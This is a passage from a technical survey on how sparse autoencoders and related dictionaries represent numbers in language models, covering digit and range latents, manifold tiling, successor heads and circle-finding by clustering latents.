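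Opposite pairs occur in trained SAEs. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied latents that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2. They multiplied the cosine similarity of two latents' encoder weights by that of their decoder directions. This score is near 1 for an opposite pair. Most latents active on over 30% of tokens had a partner with a score above 0.9. They conclude that the SAE uses two latents to represent one line. The lines they identified represent properties such as a token's position in a sentence, not parity, but the geometry is the same.

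### Separate latents for digit and size, or one for each number

A number's vector also contains information about its size. Suppose that the numbers from 0 to 99 have a digit component of length 1 and a perpendicular size component of length s, and that the size component has ten possible directions, one for each range such as 20 to 29. An SAE can describe them in two ways:

- With ten digit latents and ten range latents, two are active on every number, and the L1 cost is 1 + s.
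- With a hundred latents, each aimed at one number, a single one is active, and the cost is √(1 + s²).

| Length of the size component | Separate latents | One latent per number | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.118 | 0.382 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.414 | 0.586 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.236 | 0.764 |

If the model represented size along a straight line instead, one latent whose activation varied with size could replace the ten range latents, with the same L1 penalty.

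Single-number latents always have the lower penalty, because the vector to a point is shorter than the combined length of two perpendicular vectors that add up to it. But they take up more of the dictionary. For numbers up to 999 and ranges of a hundred, they use 1,000 latents instead of 20, which leaves 980 fewer to represent other things.

Whether a number should have its own latent therefore depends on how common it is. With s = 1 and λ = 0.1, a latent for 27 alone reduces the loss by about 0.1 × 0.586 each time 27 occurs. A latent for a feature of length 1 that the SAE doesn't yet represent reduces it by about 0.9 each time the feature occurs. The latent for 27 therefore reduces the total loss more only if 27 is more than about 15 times as common as the other feature. If the penalty is instead on the number of active latents, the threshold is nine times as common.

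The best dictionary therefore probably has separate latents for frequent numbers, such as 10 and 100, and shared digit and range latents for the rest. A larger dictionary should contain more single-number latents, because its additional latents represent rarer features.

### Digit latents and waves can describe the same subspace

Ten latents for the last digit and a set of Fourier features look like rival descriptions of a model. As linear descriptions, they can be equivalent. A function that is 1 for numbers ending in 7 and 0 for all others is a sum of waves:

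[a ends in 7] = 1/10 + (1/5)·Σ cos(2πk(a−7)/10) + (1/10)·cos(π(a−7)), with k from 1 to 4

The four values of k give the periods 10, 5, 3.33 and 2.5, and the last term has a period of 2. For a = 17, every cosine is 1, so the total is 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 1. For a = 18, the four cosines in the sum cancel and the period-2 cosine is −1, so the total is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.

Subtracting the average of the ten digit vectors removes the constant 1/10. The centred vectors add up to zero, so they span at most nine dimensions. The waves also span nine, two for each of the four circles and one for parity. Each set of directions can therefore be converted into the other, and the two sets give different coordinates for the same points.

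Models differ in how they spread the variation over these nine dimensions. If the ten digit vectors are equally far apart, each of the four circles has two ninths of the variance and parity has one ninth. If the model has only a circle of period 10, the digit vectors lie in a plane. GPT-2-XL's number embeddings fall between these two cases, since Zhou and colleagues found high peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 but none at 3.33.

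An SAE doesn't reveal which of these cases holds, because digit latents have the lower cost in both:

| Model's digit vectors | Cost with ten digit latents | Cost with latents along cosine and sine axes |
|---|---|---|
| One circle of period 10 | 1 | 1.26 |
| Ten vectors equally far apart | 1 | 2.71 |

In the second row, the wave description needs 18 latents, two for each axis, and an average of 8.2 are active on each number. Finding ten digit latents in an SAE is therefore not evidence that the model works with ten separate digits.

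Whether the circle or the separate latents describe the model better depends on which of them it uses to compute. The Clock algorithm rotates each circle by its own angle, whereas a table of digit sums would treat the ten digits as separate cases. Intervening on one wave at a time can distinguish these two methods. When Feucht and colleagues switched off two parity neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, probability moved to neighbouring numbers with the wrong parity, as expected if the model uses the period-2 component on its own.

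Something similar happens in the image classifier InceptionV1, where individual SAE latents respond to curves in a narrow range of orientations. Fel and colleagues fitted one group of 16 directions to the same activations and found that it covered all orientations. A wave that repeats every 360 degrees accounted for 59% of the group's variance, one that repeats every 180 degrees for 18%, and one that repeats every 120 degrees for 12%. The narrow latents and the waves describe the same curved shape, but the uneven distribution of variance became visible only when the directions were taken together.

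### When one manifold takes up the dictionary

An SAE has a limited number of latents, so using many of them to tile a circle could leave none for other features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) examine this risk in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. They first trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. As the number of latents increased from 4 to 8 to 24, the decoder directions spread around the circle and each latent was active on a shorter arc. The total loss fell slightly with each increase and levelled off only after dozens of latents, much as the cost formula predicts.

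They then treated SAE training as a problem of allocation. Suppose feature i is present in a share pᵢ of the vectors and has nᵢ latents. If every latent serves only one feature and the features lie in perpendicular subspaces, the total loss is

Σ pᵢ·L(nᵢ), with Σ nᵢ = N

where N is the size of the dictionary. Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequencies fall with rank as i^−(1+α) and that the loss on each feature falls as n^−β. A large α means that a few features are much more common than the rest. A small β means that a feature keeps benefiting from more latents.

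In the best allocation, one more latent is worth the same to every feature. This makes nᵢ proportional to i^−γ, with γ = (1+α)/(1+β), and leads to two outcomes:

| | β greater than α | β smaller than α |
|---|---|---|
| Where new latents go | mostly to new features | mostly to features that already have many |
| Features found | in proportion to N | in proportion to N^((1+β)/(1+α)) |
| Total loss | falls as N^−α | falls as N^−β |

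With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for example, a dictionary ten times as large finds only 5.4 times as many features. A single manifold can cause this problem. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold with a small β and every other feature needed just one latent, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

A circle of numbers is unlikely to have this effect. The excess loss from tiling it with n latents falls as 1/n², so β = 2, far above any plausible α. If each number has one fixed vector, the number of latents the circle can use is also bounded, since 1,000 latents are enough to give every integer from 0 to 999 its own. The risk is greater for features with more dimensions. On hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a β of only about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents.

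The value of α in real models is uncertain. In two SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, latent frequency falls with rank, with slopes of −0.57 and −0.74. The researchers infer an α of about 0.5 to 0.7, but warn that tiling may distort the frequencies. The inference also seems inconsistent with their formula. If frequency falls as i^−(1+α), a slope of −0.74 means that 1+α is 0.74, so α is negative and β can't be smaller than α.

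Their strongest evidence against runaway tiling comes from shapes whose radius varies. When the points' distances from the origin ranged from 0.5 to 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, presumably a pair pointing in opposite directions along each axis. That would be four latents for a circle.

The encoder's threshold may explain this. The latent for digit 7 described earlier works only at a radius of 1. At a radius of 2, its activation for 7 rises from 2 to 6.24, and it also activates for 8, at 4.24. At a radius of 0.5, it never activates. A narrow latent therefore needs a nearly constant radius. A number token has one fixed vector at the embedding, which favours tiling, but the surrounding text can change the radius in later layers.

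Dalili and Mahdavi found a similar count in TopK SAEs trained on artificial data. They counted the latents that made up 90% of the reconstruction within each feature's subspace. The count stayed near 8 for four-dimensional features and was 31.8 for 16-dimensional ones, or about two latents per dimension in both cases. When they halved the number of active latents from 64 to 32, the count for the larger features jumped to 646.8, while the count for the smaller ones stayed near 8. A tight limit on active latents thus affects larger features first, and a circle has only two dimensions.

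Michaud and colleagues also looked for tiling in Gemma Scope by measuring how similar each decoder direction was to its nearest neighbour. They found no large group of nearly identical directions, but in some SAEs, 10 to 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. They examined these latents in one SAE and found that the neighbours were never active, while many of the active latents responded to single digits or letters. They suggest that the SAE may have started to tile a manifold and then lost some of the latents.

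However, this test would miss a circle of digits. Ten latents around a circle have a similarity of only 0.81 to their neighbours, and reaching 0.97 requires about 25 latents. The researchers leave open whether real SAEs waste many latents on manifolds.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

A count of latents alone doesn't describe how they share a manifold. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish a compact solution from two kinds of tiling. In subspace capture, a fixed set S of latents, no larger than the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, reconstructs all of it:

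‖x − Σ aᵢ(x)·vᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every point x on the manifold, with the sum over i in S

In shattering, different latents are active on different parts of the manifold, with little overlap. A clear example is ten digit latents, with one active at a time. In dilution, several latents are active at each point and the active groups overlap, but no small group covers the whole manifold. For example, suppose there are 20 latents for the last digit, each active on three consecutive digits, with two starting at every digit. Six are then active on any number, and four of those six are also active on the next number. *Structuring Sparsity* and *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) also use the term shattering, and the latter illustrates all three cases on a helix.

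Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture is possible under certain conditions. The manifold must lie in a subspace with m dimensions, and exactly m latents must span that subspace. The cosine between any two decoder directions in the dictionary, ignoring its sign, must be at most μ, where

μ < 1/(2m − 1)

If the reconstruction error is also small, the m latents capture the manifold with an error of the same order. The theorem replaces the SAE's encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, an idealised procedure that selects directions one at a time and allows negative coefficients.

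For a circle, m is 2 and μ must be below one third, so the lines along any two decoder directions must be at least 70.5 degrees apart. A standard SAE can't meet this condition and also cover a circle around the origin. Because its activations are non-negative, it needs at least three directions in the plane, and among any three lines in a plane, two are at most 60 degrees apart. Opposite directions don't help, because their cosine is −1 and the condition ignores the sign. The theorem therefore shows what a good dictionary could do with signed activations, but it doesn't imply that a standard SAE can capture a circle in this compact form.

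The researchers also tested trained SAEs on artificial data. They built 48 manifolds, six versions each of eight shapes, including circles, helices, spheres and line segments. Each manifold had the same average size and a random orientation in 128-dimensional space. Every data point was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a little noise. The researchers trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million such sums, with between 3 and 25 latents active at a time.

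Capture was measured by selecting the few decoder directions that best explained a manifold's contribution, then reconstructing that contribution from those latents alone, using the activations the SAE had produced for the full sum. The share of variance explained was highest with about four active latents and lower with fewer or more.

With fewer active latents, unrelated manifolds shared the same latents. Bhalla and colleagues also call this shattering, although it differs from the orderly division of one manifold into separate parts. With many active latents, the manifolds became diluted, meaning that redundant latents were active at every point and individual latents became less specific. The researchers also report dilution in SAEs trained on Llama 3.1 8B.

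Even at the peak, four active latents can't reproduce all the manifolds in a sum exactly. A circle takes up two dimensions and a helix three, so the four manifolds together nearly always occupy more than four dimensions. Every test point also contained four manifolds, so the best setting may depend on how many features are present at once. The test data didn't vary this number.

A later test by much of the same team compared a TopK SAE with block-sparse featurizers on sums of circles, spheres and other shapes. Block-sparse featurizers switch whole groups of directions on or off and allow negative amounts within a group. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) explains that an entire circle can then, in principle, be active as one unit. Fel and colleagues matched each shape with the unit that best predicted its presence. The matched units explained 93% to 97% of the shape's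 variance for the block-sparse featurizers and about 53% for the SAE. If the SAE's unit is a single latent, part of this gap comes from the scoring, because one direction can explain at most half the variance of an evenly covered circle.

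## Number latents found in real models

Sparse dictionaries trained on language models contain separate latents for last digits, parity, ranges of values and single numbers. The sparsity penalty alone could produce all of these, so finding them is weak evidence that a model represents these properties separately. Researchers can learn more by studying how the latents work together and how altering them changes the model's output.

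### Last-digit latents in Pythia

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, used a small SAE to study attention heads that turn an item in a sequence into the next one, such as "1" into "2", "January" into "February" or "Monday" into "Tuesday". They tested heads on eight ordered sequences, including numerals, number words, months, days and letters. They called a head a successor head if it gave the correct next item a higher logit than any other item in the sequence for more than half of all the tokens. They found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. In Pythia-1.4B, a successor head in layer 12 scored eight times as high as the next-best head.

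The head works on the output of the first layer's MLP, so the path from a token t to the logits is short:

logits = W_U · W_OV · MLP₀(W_E · t)

W_E turns the token into its embedding, MLP₀ is the first MLP, W_OV is the matrix the head applies to a vector it attends to, and W_U is the final matrix.

Gould and colleagues trained an SAE with 512 latents on the output of MLP₀, using the numbers from 0 to 500, with and without a leading space, and a smaller set of words from the other sequences. For each number, they removed one latent at a time from the reconstruction and checked which removal most reduced the probability of the next number. They grouped the numbers below 100 by last digit. On average, 58.5% of the numbers in a group (such as 3, 13, 23, ..., 93) had the same most important latent.

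Each of these latents was strongly active mainly on numbers with one particular last digit. When the researchers passed a latent's direction through the successor head, the logits rose for numbers whose last digit was one higher. They averaged over 100 training runs to get ten directions, one per digit, which they call mod-10 features. The same SAE settings gave a similar pattern in Pythia-2.8B and a version of GPT-2.

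The SAE had 512 latents for 501 integers, enough for nearly every integer to have its own. It still shared many latents among numbers with the same last digit, so a large enough dictionary does not always split numbers completely. However, the selection favoured last-digit latents, because adding one usually changes only the last digit and a latent for a number's size would rarely have the largest effect on the next number.

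### Tests of the ten features

A linear probe for the last digit, trained without the SAE, found directions whose average cosine similarity with the matching mod-10 features was 0.71. Individual neurons also showed periodic patterns. Among the 16 neurons in the first MLP that mattered most for counting upwards, the most common period was 10.

Gould and colleagues then took the vector for "fifth", subtracted the feature for 5 and added the same amount of the feature for 7. If the model uses these features, the successor head should treat the result like "seventh" and produce "eighth", which it did. When the new digit was larger than the old one, swaps like this worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months.

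Exchanging last-digit features worked much less well when the new digit was smaller, because the successor head generally favours items later in the sequence. For the numbers 20 to 29, the answer was ten too high in about two thirds of these cases. A last-digit feature contains no information about the tens digit, so the head must get that information from other parts of the vector, which the ten last-digit features don't describe.

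The features transferred only partly to other sequences:

- **Number words, ordinals and Roman numerals.** The last-digit probe, trained only on numerals, made no errors on number words or ordinals, and failed on just three Roman numerals (V, X and XV).
- **Months.** The probe was right for ten of the twelve. The feature for 1 acted like November, the eleventh month, and not like January.
- **Days.** The probe was right for only four of the seven, and exchanging features did not work.
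- **Letters.** Exchanging features did not work here either.

A probe for remainders modulo 12 was correct for eight months, fewer than the last-digit probe, and a probe for remainders modulo 7 was wrong for every day of the week. Pythia therefore seems to represent months partly like ordinary decimal numbers. Feucht and colleagues similarly found that Llama 3.1 8B adds months as ordinary numbers.

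These experiments test what the ten features do, but not how they are arranged. If the last digits lie on one circle of period 10, features for neighbouring digits should have a cosine similarity of about 0.81, and features for digits five apart should point in opposite directions. If the digits are ten separate concepts, all pairs should be about equally similar.

### Cross-layer transcoders and operand plots

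An SAE describes a vector at one place in the model. To trace a computation, researchers also need to know how the latents in one layer produce those in the next. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this at Anthropic in *Circuit Tracing*. Their cross-layer transcoder reads the vector that enters each MLP and predicts what the MLPs will add to the residual stream, in that layer and all later ones:

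a(k) = ReLU(E(k)·h(k))

MLP output at layer l ≈ Σ D(k→l)·a(k), with the sum over layers k up to l

Here h(k) is the input to the MLP in layer k, E(k) computes the latent activations a(k), and D(k→l) contains the directions those latents write to in layer l. Some versions replace the ReLU with a similar function. As in an SAE, training encourages only a few latents to be active.

An attribution graph shows how strongly each active latent contributes to later latents and to the logits on a single prompt. The graph also has nodes for the reconstruction error, the part of the MLPs' output that the transcoder fails to predict.

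An operand plot helps to interpret latents that are active on sums. It is a grid with the first number, a, along one side and the second number, b, along the other, usually from 0 to 99. The shade of each square gives the latent's activation at the equals sign for that sum. Different patterns correspond to different properties:

| Pattern on the grid | Property | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One band of rows or columns | rough size of one number | a is near 36 |
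| Separate rows or columns, ten apart | last digit of one number | b ends in 9 |
| Separate dots, ten apart in both directions | last digits of both numbers | a ends in 6 and b ends in 9 |
| One diagonal band | rough size of the sum | the sum is near 92 |
| Diagonal stripes, ten apart | last digit of the sum | the sum ends in 5 |

### The sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller production models. The transcoder had about 30 million latents, according to *Paper of the Day*, a blog summary of the study. One of the paper's examples is the sum 36 + 59.

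The graph shows two parallel paths. On one path, latents for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a latent for sums near 92. On the other, latents for numbers that end in 6 and in 9 activate a "lookup" latent for this pair of digits, which in turn activates latents for sums that end in 5. Together these results determine the answer, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

The estimate, like the long-period waves that Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2-XL, only has to be approximately right, and any value from 91 to 99 would work. The model also does not have to carry a 1 from the units to the tens, because the estimate already includes the carry.

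The lookup latents are also active outside written arithmetic. The one for 6 and 9 responds in tables of times and in journal citations, where predicting the next number requires adding two others. For example, a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960 published volume 36 in 1995. The year is 1959 + 36, and these two numbers end in 9 and 6. The latent therefore seems to represent a step of addition that isn't specific to one prompt format.

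### Why lookup latents do not rule out the Clock

A transcoder would probably contain lookup latents, each for one pair of digits, even if the model added with the Clock algorithm. These latents look like entries in a memorised addition table. The Clock has no such entries, because it reaches the final digit 5 in the same way for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8.

Suppose the vector entering the MLP contains the two numbers separately, as the sum of one part that depends on a and another that depends on b. Before the ReLU, a latent's value then has the form p(a) + q(b), and the latent is active when this exceeds some threshold θ. If it is active for both 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, then

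p(6) + q(9) > θ and p(7) + q(8) > θ

Adding the two inequalities and regrouping the terms gives

[p(6) + q(8)] + [p(7) + q(9)] > 2θ

At least one of the brackets must exceed θ, so the latent is also active for 6 + 8 or 7 + 9, whose sums end in 4 and 6. A latent that is active only for sums ending in 5 can therefore cover just one ordered pair of last digits. Ten such pairs give a sum ending in 5, and covering all ten possible last digits of the sum this way takes 100 latents.

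A dictionary could avoid lookup latents by using broad latents whose errors cancel, as the neurons of small networks trained on modular addition do. But then many latents would have to be active on every sum, which the sparsity penalty discourages. A transcoder should therefore find lookup latents both in a model that stores a table and in one that multiplies waves. Later layers don't need them, because once the model has written the sum to the residual stream, a single latent can detect that it ends in 5.

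### Parity and multiples of five in GPT-2 Small

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies the same method to a number-comparison task. GPT-2 Small should continue the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number larger than 11. The transcoder had 49,152 latents in each of the model's 12 layers, or 589,824 in total, and an average of 79 were active at a time. Goodfire selected the most influential latents for this one prompt, then varied the starting year to see which answers each latent made more likely.

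Some of these latents make larger answers more likely in general. One, for example, raises the logits of answers above about 15 and lowers those below. Others in the same dictionary affect the answer only for a narrow range of starting years. One has an effect only when the starting year is between 6 and 14, and another only when it is 11.

Goodfire also found periodic patterns that the task doesn't obviously need:

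- One latent favours even answers when the starting year is odd. In ordinary text it is active before the second half of contrasts such as "pros and cons", so it may represent opposition more generally.
- Another favours numbers ending in 2 when the starting year ends in 1.
- A third favours multiples of 5 and suppresses the numbers next to them, which end in 1, 4, 6 and 9.

The last pattern fits a wave with a period of 2.5 better than one with a period of 5. Both waves equal 1 at multiples of 5, but one step away the period-5 wave is at 0.31 and the period-2.5 wave is at −0.81. GPT-2-XL's number embeddings have a peak at period 2.5, so GPT-2 Small may also have this component. However, one latent is only weak evidence, and a last-digit code could produce the same preferences.

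Goodfire picked these examples by hand, and the latents didn't always behave the same way in the test prompts as in ordinary text. The latent that affected answers only for the starting year 11 was active in text before many numbers below 30. Goodfire also used a single odd starting year, 1711, to select latents, so it may have missed some of the structure, such as a possible second latent that handles even starting years. Goodfire suggests comparing transcoder latents with Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix in future work.

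### One quantity as a curve and as ten latents

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) gives the fullest description of a quantity that appears both as a curve and as a set of latents. The quantity is the number of characters since the last line break, not an integer token. Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks this count to predict where each line ends in text with a fixed line width, although its input is tokens rather than individual characters.

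The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and examined the model with a crosscoder, a type of sparse dictionary that covers several layers. Ten of its 10 million latents responded smoothly to the character count. For example, one was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges became wider as the count increased. At most counts, two neighbouring latents were active together.

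Gurnee and colleagues also averaged the model's vectors for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation between these averages, which formed a twisting curve that resembles a helix in its three main dimensions. Vectors rebuilt from the ten latents alone followed the curve closely, with slight bends near each latent's direction. Each latent covers part of the curve, and positions between two latents depend on how active each one is.

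The counts do not lie along a straight line, but a linear probe still predicted them with an R² of 0.985, so a line would also have seemed a good description. Probes for a number's size in other models could be misleading in the same way.

Two interventions showed that the model uses the six-dimensional space. Removing it greatly increased the prediction error at line breaks but had little effect elsewhere. In a prompt where the true count was 42, the researchers replaced the average vector for 42 with the average for another count, within the six dimensions only. This changed whether the model ended the line.

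### Slow waves in the character count

The curve also has a simple description in terms of waves. Gurnee and colleagues consider an idealised case in which N counts lie on a closed loop, and each one should resemble its neighbours but no others. This would require many dimensions. If the model has only five, the best approximation keeps a constant and the two slowest waves. The similarity between counts a distance d apart is then

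s(d) = c₀ + c₁·cos(2πd/N) + c₂·cos(4πd/N)

For a very narrow peak, c₁ and c₂ are both twice c₀. The similarity, scaled to 1 at d = 0, falls to −0.2 a quarter of the way around the loop and rises to 0.2 on the opposite side. Gurnee and colleagues found this kind of pattern, which they call ringing, in the average vectors, the probes and the latents' decoder directions. Replacing the curve's principal components with the same number of waves lost at most 10% of the variance.

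Unlike the waves in the generalized helix, these have periods, such as 150 and 75, that depend on the length of the whole range and not on the decimal system. The model's count is also imprecise, with a typical error of about five characters in the probes, so parity and the last digit would be of little use. The study therefore shows how latents cover a smooth curve, but it can't show how they divide up the shorter circles of integer tokens.

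Some of the model's attention heads detect that a line is almost full by comparing the current count with the width of earlier lines. Each head shifts the curve of counts along itself so that a count lines up with a slightly larger line width. On each wave, this shift is a rotation by a fixed angle. A linear map can perform the shift because its size is the same for every count, but a linear map could not add two varying numbers.

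Latents describe the same comparison as a table of interactions. If ten latents represented the count and ten the line width, describing one head would require up to 100 connection strengths. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra detail a "complexity tax". The latents were still essential to the discovery. They had first tried to study the task with only probes and interventions, but did not yet know that the model represents the current count and the line width separately.

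### Do larger dictionaries cut the curve more finely?

Gurnee and colleagues compared crosscoders of different sizes and found that their latents covered very similar ranges, which gradually widened at higher counts. This matters because if a larger dictionary always divided a curve into shorter pieces, the number of latents would depend more on the dictionary than on the model. They suggest that the ranges are similar because all the dictionaries share a starting point at the beginning of the line, where the count is zero.

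Some latents split by a property other than the character count. Three covered the same range of about 20 to 45 characters, but one was active for all line widths, one mainly for wide lines and one mainly near the end of a line.

These results are evidence against the runaway tiling that Michaud and colleagues considered, at least for this curve. Integer tokens could behave differently because each token from 0 to 999 has an exact identity that a single-number latent could represent. The count is a noisy estimate, which limits the benefit of narrow latents.

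### Years, ages and temperatures in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues studied SAEs on the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B at layer 19. They trained five types on 500 million tokens of text, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. Besides standard and TopK SAEs, they used three other designs:

- BatchTopK SAEs limit the average number of active latents over a batch of tokens.
- JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each latent.
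- Matryoshka SAEs contain smaller dictionaries nested within larger ones.

For the main experiments, the researchers used only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance in the model's vectors. They tested nine concepts, including colours, days and places. Plain integers and sums were not among them, but three of the concepts involve numbers in sentences:

| Concept | Sentence | Number of examples | Where the vector comes from |
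|---|---|---|---|
| Years | "The date is", followed by a year | 199 | the last token of the year |
| Temperature | "Today it's … degrees Fahrenheit outside" | 150 | the word "outside" |
| Age | "They are … years old." | 99 | the end of the sentence |

Only the vectors for years come from a number token. The vectors for age and temperature come from a later token, so attention must have carried the information there.

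Bhalla and colleagues tested how many latents a concept needs by adding one latent at a time, using the selection test they had run on artificial data. Under subspace capture, the reconstruction should stop improving once there are as many latents as the shape has dimensions. Averaged over concepts and SAE types, it kept improving well beyond that point, which the researchers classify as dilution.

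This average combines numbers with very different concepts, so it does not show how many latents it takes to represent years. It may also overstate the dilution for some concepts, such as formality. Sentences that differ in formality also differ in their words and topics, and some of the latents may explain those differences instead.

### Last-digit and decade latents for years

Bhalla and colleagues plotted the activations of each SAE's ten most relevant latents against the year. In most of the SAEs, some latents were active only on years with the same last digit, while others indicated the decade. The researchers describe the years as forming a helix, so these latents look like the separate digit and range latents that an SAE could use to represent one.

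However, Llama's tokenizer offers a simpler explanation. It splits numbers above 999 from the left, so 1987 becomes 198 and 7. The vectors in this experiment therefore come from a token that contains only the last digit. A latent that is active in 1967, 1977 and 1987 may only be detecting the token 7, and a decade latent may reflect the preceding token, such as 198. The experiment doesn't show that Llama separates out the last digit of a single-token number such as 347.

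The types of SAE also divided the same shape differently. For days of the week, the regions in which different latents were most active had boundaries based on angle in TopK SAEs and boundaries closer to straight cuts in standard SAEs. Bhalla and colleagues found that decoder directions matched only weakly between SAEs, but activations matched closely when they compared only points from one concept's shape. So the choice of SAE changes the individual latents but largely preserves the geometry of their combined activations. This also fits the stable ranges in Claude, where the dictionaries were of the same kind but differed in size.

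### What Gemma Scope and Llama Scope could show

Researchers can look for number latents in public collections of SAEs without training a new one. However, the single-digit latents that Michaud and colleagues noticed in Gemma Scope are weak evidence about circular representations, because each digit is a separate token in Gemma 2. An SAE could learn a latent for the token 7 just as it learns one for a common word.

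Gemma splits 27 into the tokens 2 and 7, so its vector at the 7 combines that token with information about the earlier 2. Latents for the last digit and the tens digit would therefore be likely even if the model never represented 27 as a whole. A helix for the whole number could form only in later layers, after attention has combined the digits. A search of Gemma Scope would have to focus on those layers and compare numbers that end in the same token but have different earlier digits.

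Llama Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for Llama 3.1 8B, is better suited to a direct comparison because Kantamneni and Tegmark have already fitted a helix to that model's representations of single-token numbers below 100. Researchers could run those representations through the SAE for the same layer, reconstruct each one using only the latents that respond to numbers, and fit the helix again. If the circles and the line remain, the latents together preserve the shape, even if each one covers only part of it.

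Patching the rebuilt vectors into the model during addition problems would test whether they also preserve the information the model uses. A reconstruction can explain most of the variance and still lose a small circle that the model needs to determine the last digit. Another test would be to remove the latents for one digit. If they describe part of a circle, the remaining latents should give a distorted angle and make errors at neighbouring digits more likely. If the model treats the ten digits as unrelated, the errors should not follow this pattern.

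## Attempts to regroup latents into the circle or helix

When a sparse autoencoder has divided a circle among many latents, researchers can still recover the circle if they find those latents and look at the vectors they jointly reconstruct. Finding the group among tens of thousands of latents is hard without knowing in advance what it represents. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats this search as a separate problem. Researchers have grouped latents by the directions they add to the reconstruction and by when they are active. They have also built dictionaries whose units are planes or larger subspaces from the start.

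### Clustering decoder directions

Engels and colleagues grouped latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. When training spreads many latents around a circle, neighbouring latents point in similar directions, while latents for unrelated features should be nearly perpendicular to them. The method has three steps:

1. Cluster the latents whose decoder directions are similar.
2. Run many of the model's vectors through the SAE and rebuild each one from the latents of a single cluster. Skip vectors on which none of these latents is active.
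3. Apply principal component analysis to the rebuilt vectors and look for shapes that need more than one dimension.

In a test on artificial data, each point lay on one of two circles in perpendicular planes. The clusters matched the two planes exactly. This was an easy case because the two circles never contributed to the same point.

For GPT-2 small, the researchers divided about 25,000 latents from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters. Their SAE for layer 8 of Mistral 7B had 65,536 latents, too many for the same algorithm, so they linked each latent to its two nearest neighbours and deleted links with a similarity below 0.5. They treated each connected set of latents as a cluster, which gave about 2,700 clusters.

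### Scoring the clusters

To avoid relying only on plots, Engels and colleagues turned their definition of an irreducible feature into two scores for a set of points f in a plane:

separability index = min I(a; b), over all rotations of the plane

mixture index = max P(|v·f + c| < ε·√E[(v·f + c)²]), over all directions v and offsets c

Here a and b are the two coordinates after a rotation, and I(a; b) is their mutual information, which measures how much knowing one coordinate reduces uncertainty about the other. A higher separability index means the points are harder to separate into independent parts, despite what the name suggests. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow band, whose width depends on ε (set to 0.1 in the tests). A circle should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

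The mixture index could distinguish last digits arranged on a circle from last digits represented by unrelated vectors. Ten digits evenly spaced on a circle give an index of 30%, because no band contains more than three of them. Ten unrelated vectors, all equally far apart, give 90%, because the nine digits other than 7, for example, have the same position along the direction that singles out 7, so they fit in one band. In practice the contrast would be less clear, because Engels and colleagues averaged the scores over planes formed by pairs of principal components, and each plane shows only two of the nine dimensions that ten unrelated vectors occupy.

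### Days, months and years, but no integers

Engels and colleagues used the method to find circles for days, months and years of the 20th century in GPT-2, and for days and months in Mistral. When they ranked the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by a combination of the two scores, days came 9th, months 28th and years 15th. Months came 105th when they combined the scores another way. The scores therefore narrow the search, but people still have to recognise the circles. The researchers inspected about 500 clusters for GPT-2 and 2,000 for Mistral.

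The clusters also showed where related concepts lie relative to each other, which a list of separate latents would not show. In Mistral, "winter" was between December and January, and "weekend" was between Saturday and Sunday.

No circle for plain integers appeared. The closest case is the circle for the years from 1900 to 1999. If the years go around it once, its period is about 100, like the longest period in the generalized helix. Engels and colleagues did not test whether this circle is connected with arithmetic. It may also be an open curve, as Karkada and colleagues' theory predicts for historical years, since a curve that almost closes could look like a circle in a two-dimensional plot.

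Engels and colleagues don't know why they found so few shapes. They may have failed to recognise some, the clustering may be too weak, most features may have more than two dimensions, or there may be few to find.

For integers, the clustering itself could be part of the problem. Suppose each latent points at a single number from 0 to 99 on four equally large circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Leaving out the helix's line, the similarities are:

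| Latents for | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| 27 and 37 | 0.95 |
| 27 and 47 | 0.83 |
| 27 and 29 | 0.37 |
| 27 and 28 | 0.28 |
| 27 and 32 | −0.01 |

Only numbers with the same last digit reach the threshold of 0.5. The procedure used for Mistral would therefore cut this helix into ten clusters, one of which would contain 7, 17, 27 and so on. Within each cluster, the positions on the three shorter circles never change, so only the period-100 circle would be visible.

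A dictionary with separate latents for digits and ranges would produce a different split. The digit latents could form one cluster and the range latents another, since the two kinds point in perpendicular directions. Latents for even and odd numbers would probably stay apart too, because they point in opposite directions.

### Do models use the regrouped circles?

Engels and colleagues asked models questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months, while Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 has circles for both days and months but answered only 8 and 10, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

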